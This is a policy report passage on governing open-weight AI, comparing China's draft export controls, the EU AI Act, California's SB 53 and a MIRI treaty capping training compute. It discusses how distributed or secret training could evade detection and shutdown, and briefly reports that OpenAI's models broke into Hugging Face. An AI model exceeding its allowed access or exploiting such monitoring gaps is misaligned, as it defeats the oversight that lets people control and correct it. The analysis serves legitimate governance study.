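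Businesses already have to plan for the draft controls. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes uncertainty about future releases and commercial use for Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen. Poorer countries may have fewer alternatives. An article in Lawfare compares free Chinese weights with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Ethiopia once bought. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. Changing models is easier than replacing a phone network, but it would be harder for a country that has also built its datacentres and services around one supplier.

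A limit would help defenders by lengthening the lag. If Chinese developers had not published any of their better models, an attacker relying on open weights in early December would have had to use Amazon's Ergo instead of K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measurements, that would have nearly doubled defenders' time to prepare. The gain would shrink as American open models improved, and defenders would get no extra time against hackers working for the Chinese state, who could presumably still use the unpublished models.

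### Whether the licence would be a safety review

As drafted, the controls would be a poor safety review. The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and its estimated value. Neither Exame nor ChinaTalk describes a question about safety test results. An automatic licence would also leave officials no time to run a safety test.

The three conditions don't measure danger directly either. Size and training compute are rough guides to what a model can do. Under the ranking condition, a model might even need a licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world.

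The hacking entries are closer to a real test because they set technical benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. Akin's list of AI entries includes nothing similar for biology. A separate entry would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it covers laboratory methods, not what an AI model can explain.

Government pressure may still be making models safer. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. They link this, and a similar step by Moonshot, to official warnings. The draft is unlikely to explain Moonshot's step, because it appeared only a week before the company launched K3.1 Pro, too late to change the training data. Moonshot may have been responding to the ministry's earlier consultations, its own concerns, or both.

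A proper review could come from elsewhere in the government. In early November, the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. If Beijing required models to meet those standards before open release, it could use the export licence to enforce them before anyone could download the weights. CNAS warns that reviewers could still misjudge a model, because nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, and a model that passed by mistake would spread worldwide.

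Other countries would also need to know how China had tested a model and what it had found, but the draft would not require developers to share the methods or the results with them.

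## Rules based on training compute: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and a proposed treaty

Under China's draft, training a model with 10²⁶ operations or more would be one reason for a developer to need an export licence. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, both already in force, each use a compute threshold to determine which developers must examine their models for severe dangers, but neither law limits how much training anyone may do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think AI developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, have proposed a treaty that would set such a limit.

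### Why regulators chose compute

Lawmakers would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A developer does know roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to buy or rent the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs need advanced chips, whose sale governments can restrict, and sites that draw so much power that governments can find them. By contrast, a new training method can spread through a single published paper.

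The sites are also expensive, and only about a dozen companies own enough of them to train a frontier model. A high threshold therefore exempts almost every university, start-up and hobbyist.

Training compute is still a rough guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses when it runs. Training compute figures are also hard to check. Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own reports. An electricity meter can reveal a large computing site, but on its own it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

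### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, one that people can use for many tasks. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

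Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains, but their providers still need the copyright policy and the summary. The Act uses "open source" more loosely than this report does, because it doesn't require providers to release the training data. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), the licence must let people use the model without restrictions and modify its weights, and the provider must publish information about its training and architecture.

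Uploading a model to Hugging Face is therefore not enough to qualify for the exemption. *Studying AI Act Mentions* cites a finding that fewer than half of the models there have a model card (a page describing the model), so many publishers may wrongly believe they are exempt. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify either, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

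Even a model with the right licence loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act links this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high capability alone should not be enough to classify a model as a systemic risk, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose one. If regulators accepted this reading, it would help closed developers much more than open ones, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

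Providers in the systemic-risk class must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they must report serious incidents. A typical way to reduce the risk is to restrict who can use the model, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). An open-weight developer can't do that after release. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows for this by directing open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

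A dangerous model can also fall outside the class. *The Case for ESM3* examines a protein model that could make biological weapons easier to develop. It concludes that the Act seems to impose no duty to restrict access to ESM3, because its text is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines are narrow. A specialised biology model may therefore escape duties that apply to a much larger chatbot with less knowledge of viruses.

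### What the Commission can do to a provider

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures, fine the provider and have a model taken off the market. These powers also apply to companies outside the EU that supply the European market, including Moonshot AI and OpenAI.

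A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for small developers. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%.

The Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent two sets of binding information requests. The first went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, whom the Commission didn't name, and covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor models already on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

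An open-weight developer can answer the question about monitoring only for its own service, not for private copies.

The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office may need both sources of information. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

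Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it.

Evaluation is the most useful of these powers for open weights, provided it happens before the weights are published. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act doesn't require providers to wait for the Commission's approval, so a developer could publish the weights before an evaluation was finished.

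### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass this threshold after its first release if its developer keeps training it.

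The law has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- summarise their risk assessments for each new model and say how far outsiders took part;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

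SB 53 doesn't exempt open models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification, which covers publishing the weights. Its security requirements apply only to unreleased weights, since securing weights that anyone can download would serve no purpose.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't count information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is stricter than the usual idea of marginal risk, because a developer couldn't dismiss its model's help with a biological weapon by pointing to a rival's open model that gives the same help. Moonshot made a similar argument when it justified K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by comparing them with those of existing closed models.

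A federal law may replace SB 53. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act as a national version of the same framework that would permanently override state rules. It also reports an early objection that a regulator could use the Act against open models by moving its thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any model, whatever it can do. This is right, but a law still needs clear limits on how a regulator may change its thresholds.

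### Which open models are over the lines

Take a model with 60 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is

6 × 60 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is just over the EU's threshold and about a ninth of California's. Its developer would lose the EU's open-source exemption and have to assess the risk of large-scale harm, but would have no obligations under SB 53.

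The table compares this example with real open-weight models. The figure for gpt-oss-120b comes from the MIRI proposal.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% | 0.5% |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 34% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 5% |
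| Example model | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 110% | 11% |
| Largest Chinese runs by October 2026 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 200% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

Kimi K3 is almost certainly above the EU's threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold with 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. None of the models in the table comes close to California's threshold, but xAI's closed Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is well above it. SB 53 therefore applies mainly to closed models for now, though it would also cover a company that published the weights of a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4.

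Neither law can do much once the weights are public. The Commission could order Moonshot to stop offering K3 in the EU, and European hosts would probably have to drop it, but people could keep using their own copies. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk, but the developer of an open model may never discover one. The law also counts harm from unauthorised changes to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but people who download an open model usually have permission to change it.

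SB 53 doesn't pass these duties on to everyone who builds on a model either. A developer seems to count as a frontier developer only if it has itself used more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company like Anysphere would not become one by lightly adapting another company's model.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions so that they still describe the frontier.

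Better training methods call for a change in the opposite direction. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years a developer could match the example model with

1.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

far below both lines. The model would be just as capable, but the EU would no longer presume that it posed a systemic risk.

A regulator therefore has to raise the threshold to follow the frontier, but lower it to keep covering a particular danger. Lowering it brings more small developers under the rules every year. Covering a particular danger matters more for open models, because they usually reach a capability later and with less compute. California's legislature saw the problem and wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation.

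Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies instead of setting rules for particular models. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI when it published gpt-oss-120b, even though the model used half the training compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. It would work less well for a small developer that distils a dangerous model cheaply, or for one with no presence in the regulating country.

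### The treaty proposed by MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above a compute threshold. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), contained a draft moratorium based on treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer draft sets specific limits and describes how countries would check on one another.

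| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in declared facilities open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips there and go on running existing models. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

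The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At half their top speed for eight-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years, to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues consider this slow enough to be impractical.

The treaty would stop the production of leading open models along with closed ones. A new model as large as DeepSeek V3 would be illegal, and so would Marin's model, even though Marin's developers publish everything they do. Covenant-72B would be small enough to qualify for approval, but American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the training facility. A run spread over volunteers' machines has no such facility, so the treaty would in effect rule out decentralised training of any significant size.

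Open models that already exist would remain in use. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Many have public weights, and the researchers accept that nobody can stop people from running those. They hope to prevent only large improvements to these models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages. They also argue that a pause by one country wouldn't last. If the United States stopped alone, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months, which is close to the lag between open and closed models.

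### Why the treaty restrains training and leaves use alone

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could make a future restriction impossible, even if governments wanted one. Barnett helped draft the treaty and uses it as the model for such a restriction.

The argument for focusing on training is that it needs far more hardware than running a model does. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few are enough to run it. To control a dangerous model's use, governments would have to find and watch small clusters worldwide.

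The treaty would also cap the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Kimi K3, an open model with a download of about 1,560 gigabytes, would be slightly too large to fit, but GLM-5, another open model, would fit easily at 744 gigabytes. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, and models the size of GLM-5 support that view.

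Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem either. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved checkpoints. A government could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett therefore concludes that never training the model is much easier.

All of this assumes that existing models are safe to keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement looks less secure now that METR estimates that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If such models count as dangerous, the treaty would also have to restrict their use, which its drafters wanted to avoid.

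### How governments could lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that could defeat a policy of restraint. Three of them bear directly on open and decentralised AI.

**More efficient training.** Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP today, the time until someone could train its equal with 10²⁴ would be

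ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years, or ln 100 ÷ ln 60 ≈ 1.1 years.

Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and watching smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, limits on compute would no longer work.

This is why the treaty restricts research. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the restrictions would cover much of the published work that open developers rely on to catch up, and Barnett would have them include research on distributed training. The restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

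Most AI computing power is in a few large datacentres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggled chips leave no sales records. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips. Even if 99% of the world's chips were in known places, the other 1% could be enough for a large secret training run.

Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to track but would take away much of what people value in open models. A hospital would find it harder to buy a server to keep patient records on its own premises, and a decentralised network would have fewer independent machines to draw on.

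Barnett thinks it may be effectively impossible to stop people from using a catastrophically dangerous model once its weights are public, if the model is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster. Theft of the weights could have the same result, so banning open releases would not remove this danger.

Barnett rates the release of such a model and continued progress in efficiency as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse. Nobody knows how much of any of these would be too much. Barnett therefore recommends that governments prepare early by tracking chips, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, and sharing information between the United States and China. These steps alone would not stop anyone from training a model.

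### Detection and shutdown when training is spread out

The treaty depends on finding large training runs, and both laws depend on attributing each run to a developer. Kryś and colleagues warn that spreading training over several places or owners makes both tasks harder, so thresholds become less reliable. In 2025, they were uncertain how likely anyone was to exploit this. They call for better identity checks on cloud customers and ways to recognise large training workloads, and found that work on both was too slow.

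Ansari's review describes one set of tests in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The datacentres' owners were cooperating, and nobody had systematically tested the method against people trying to hide their training.

Training runs could also be hard to shut down. In a true peer-to-peer network, Kryś and colleagues explain, the machines would coordinate themselves and reorganise when some left, so officials would have nobody to send an order to. Developers are working on ways to run finished models over these networks too, which could make large-scale use harder to stop.

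No such network has trained a large model yet, and the existing projects still depend on individual companies. Shutdown is therefore mainly a future problem, whereas recalling open weights is already a problem now.

### How far compute limits can still work

Kryś and colleagues still think compute matters, and they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant for the foreseeable future. Methods that need less communication don't reduce the number of operations, so the owners of the most chips keep their advantage. Fast memory also accounts for almost half the cost of some of the most advanced chips, which makes the best hardware too expensive for most people.

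The record of decentralised projects supports this. In 2025, Prime Intellect hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. In 2026, Covenant-72B was still far less capable than o3. If the compute used in decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, a run could reach the EU's threshold about a year after Covenant-72B, but that rate is already hard to sustain.

Tracking large concentrations of advanced chips also looks feasible. Scher and colleagues note that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and that only one company makes a machine essential to producing them. They believe intelligence services could probably find a datacentre with as few as 10,000 H100s. But the treaty's limit is 16 H100s, and they admit that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

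Better monitoring hardware may arrive too late. Ansari reports an estimate that meters built into chips need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. Even in the faster case, efficiency would have improved by a factor of

3^5.5 ≈ 420

at the slowest rate Barnett cites. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors on site. They hope that engineers could fit existing chips with monitoring devices within one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

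Decentralised AI may also have political benefits. Kryś and colleagues argue that models owned by many people could protect individuals and countries from depending on a few companies. Decentralised training could also use private data, such as readings from people's cars, without the owners handing it over. Some of this protection would disappear if governments consolidated and monitored nearly all powerful chips.

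Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to monitor datacentres and track researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. But the treaty would give two governments a veto over the world's AI development, and a country that now runs its own copy of Qwen might not see that as protection against concentrated power.

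### Stopping the frontier and leaving open weights alone

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, argues for restraining only frontier development. It identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them, as the most urgent danger. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to halt frontier development and says this doesn't require a ban on open weights.

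The argument is that current open models are not intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to improve themselves in this way. Smaller developers also lack the computing power for the research. The leading companies have stronger internal models and far more chips, and danielms thinks their advantage is probably growing.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a similar view for a different reason. It is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last, but sees no need to spend political effort on banning them. It assumes that closed models are aligned and stay about six months ahead of open ones. If the open models were dangerous, the closed models would have those six months to warn people and prepare a response.

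danielms is right about where self-improvement is most likely to begin. The case is weaker for misuse, because a criminal with GLM-5.3 can build exploits without any new breakthrough at the frontier. Open models also already contribute to AI research in a small way, as an early version of K3 did during its own development.

If a halt stopped OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot, Moonshot could reach the frontier within months, and its next model would then be the kind that danielms wants to prevent. A lasting halt would therefore have to cover open developers' largest training runs, though people could keep and use the open models already published. The MIRI treaty would do the same, but with a much lower limit on new training.
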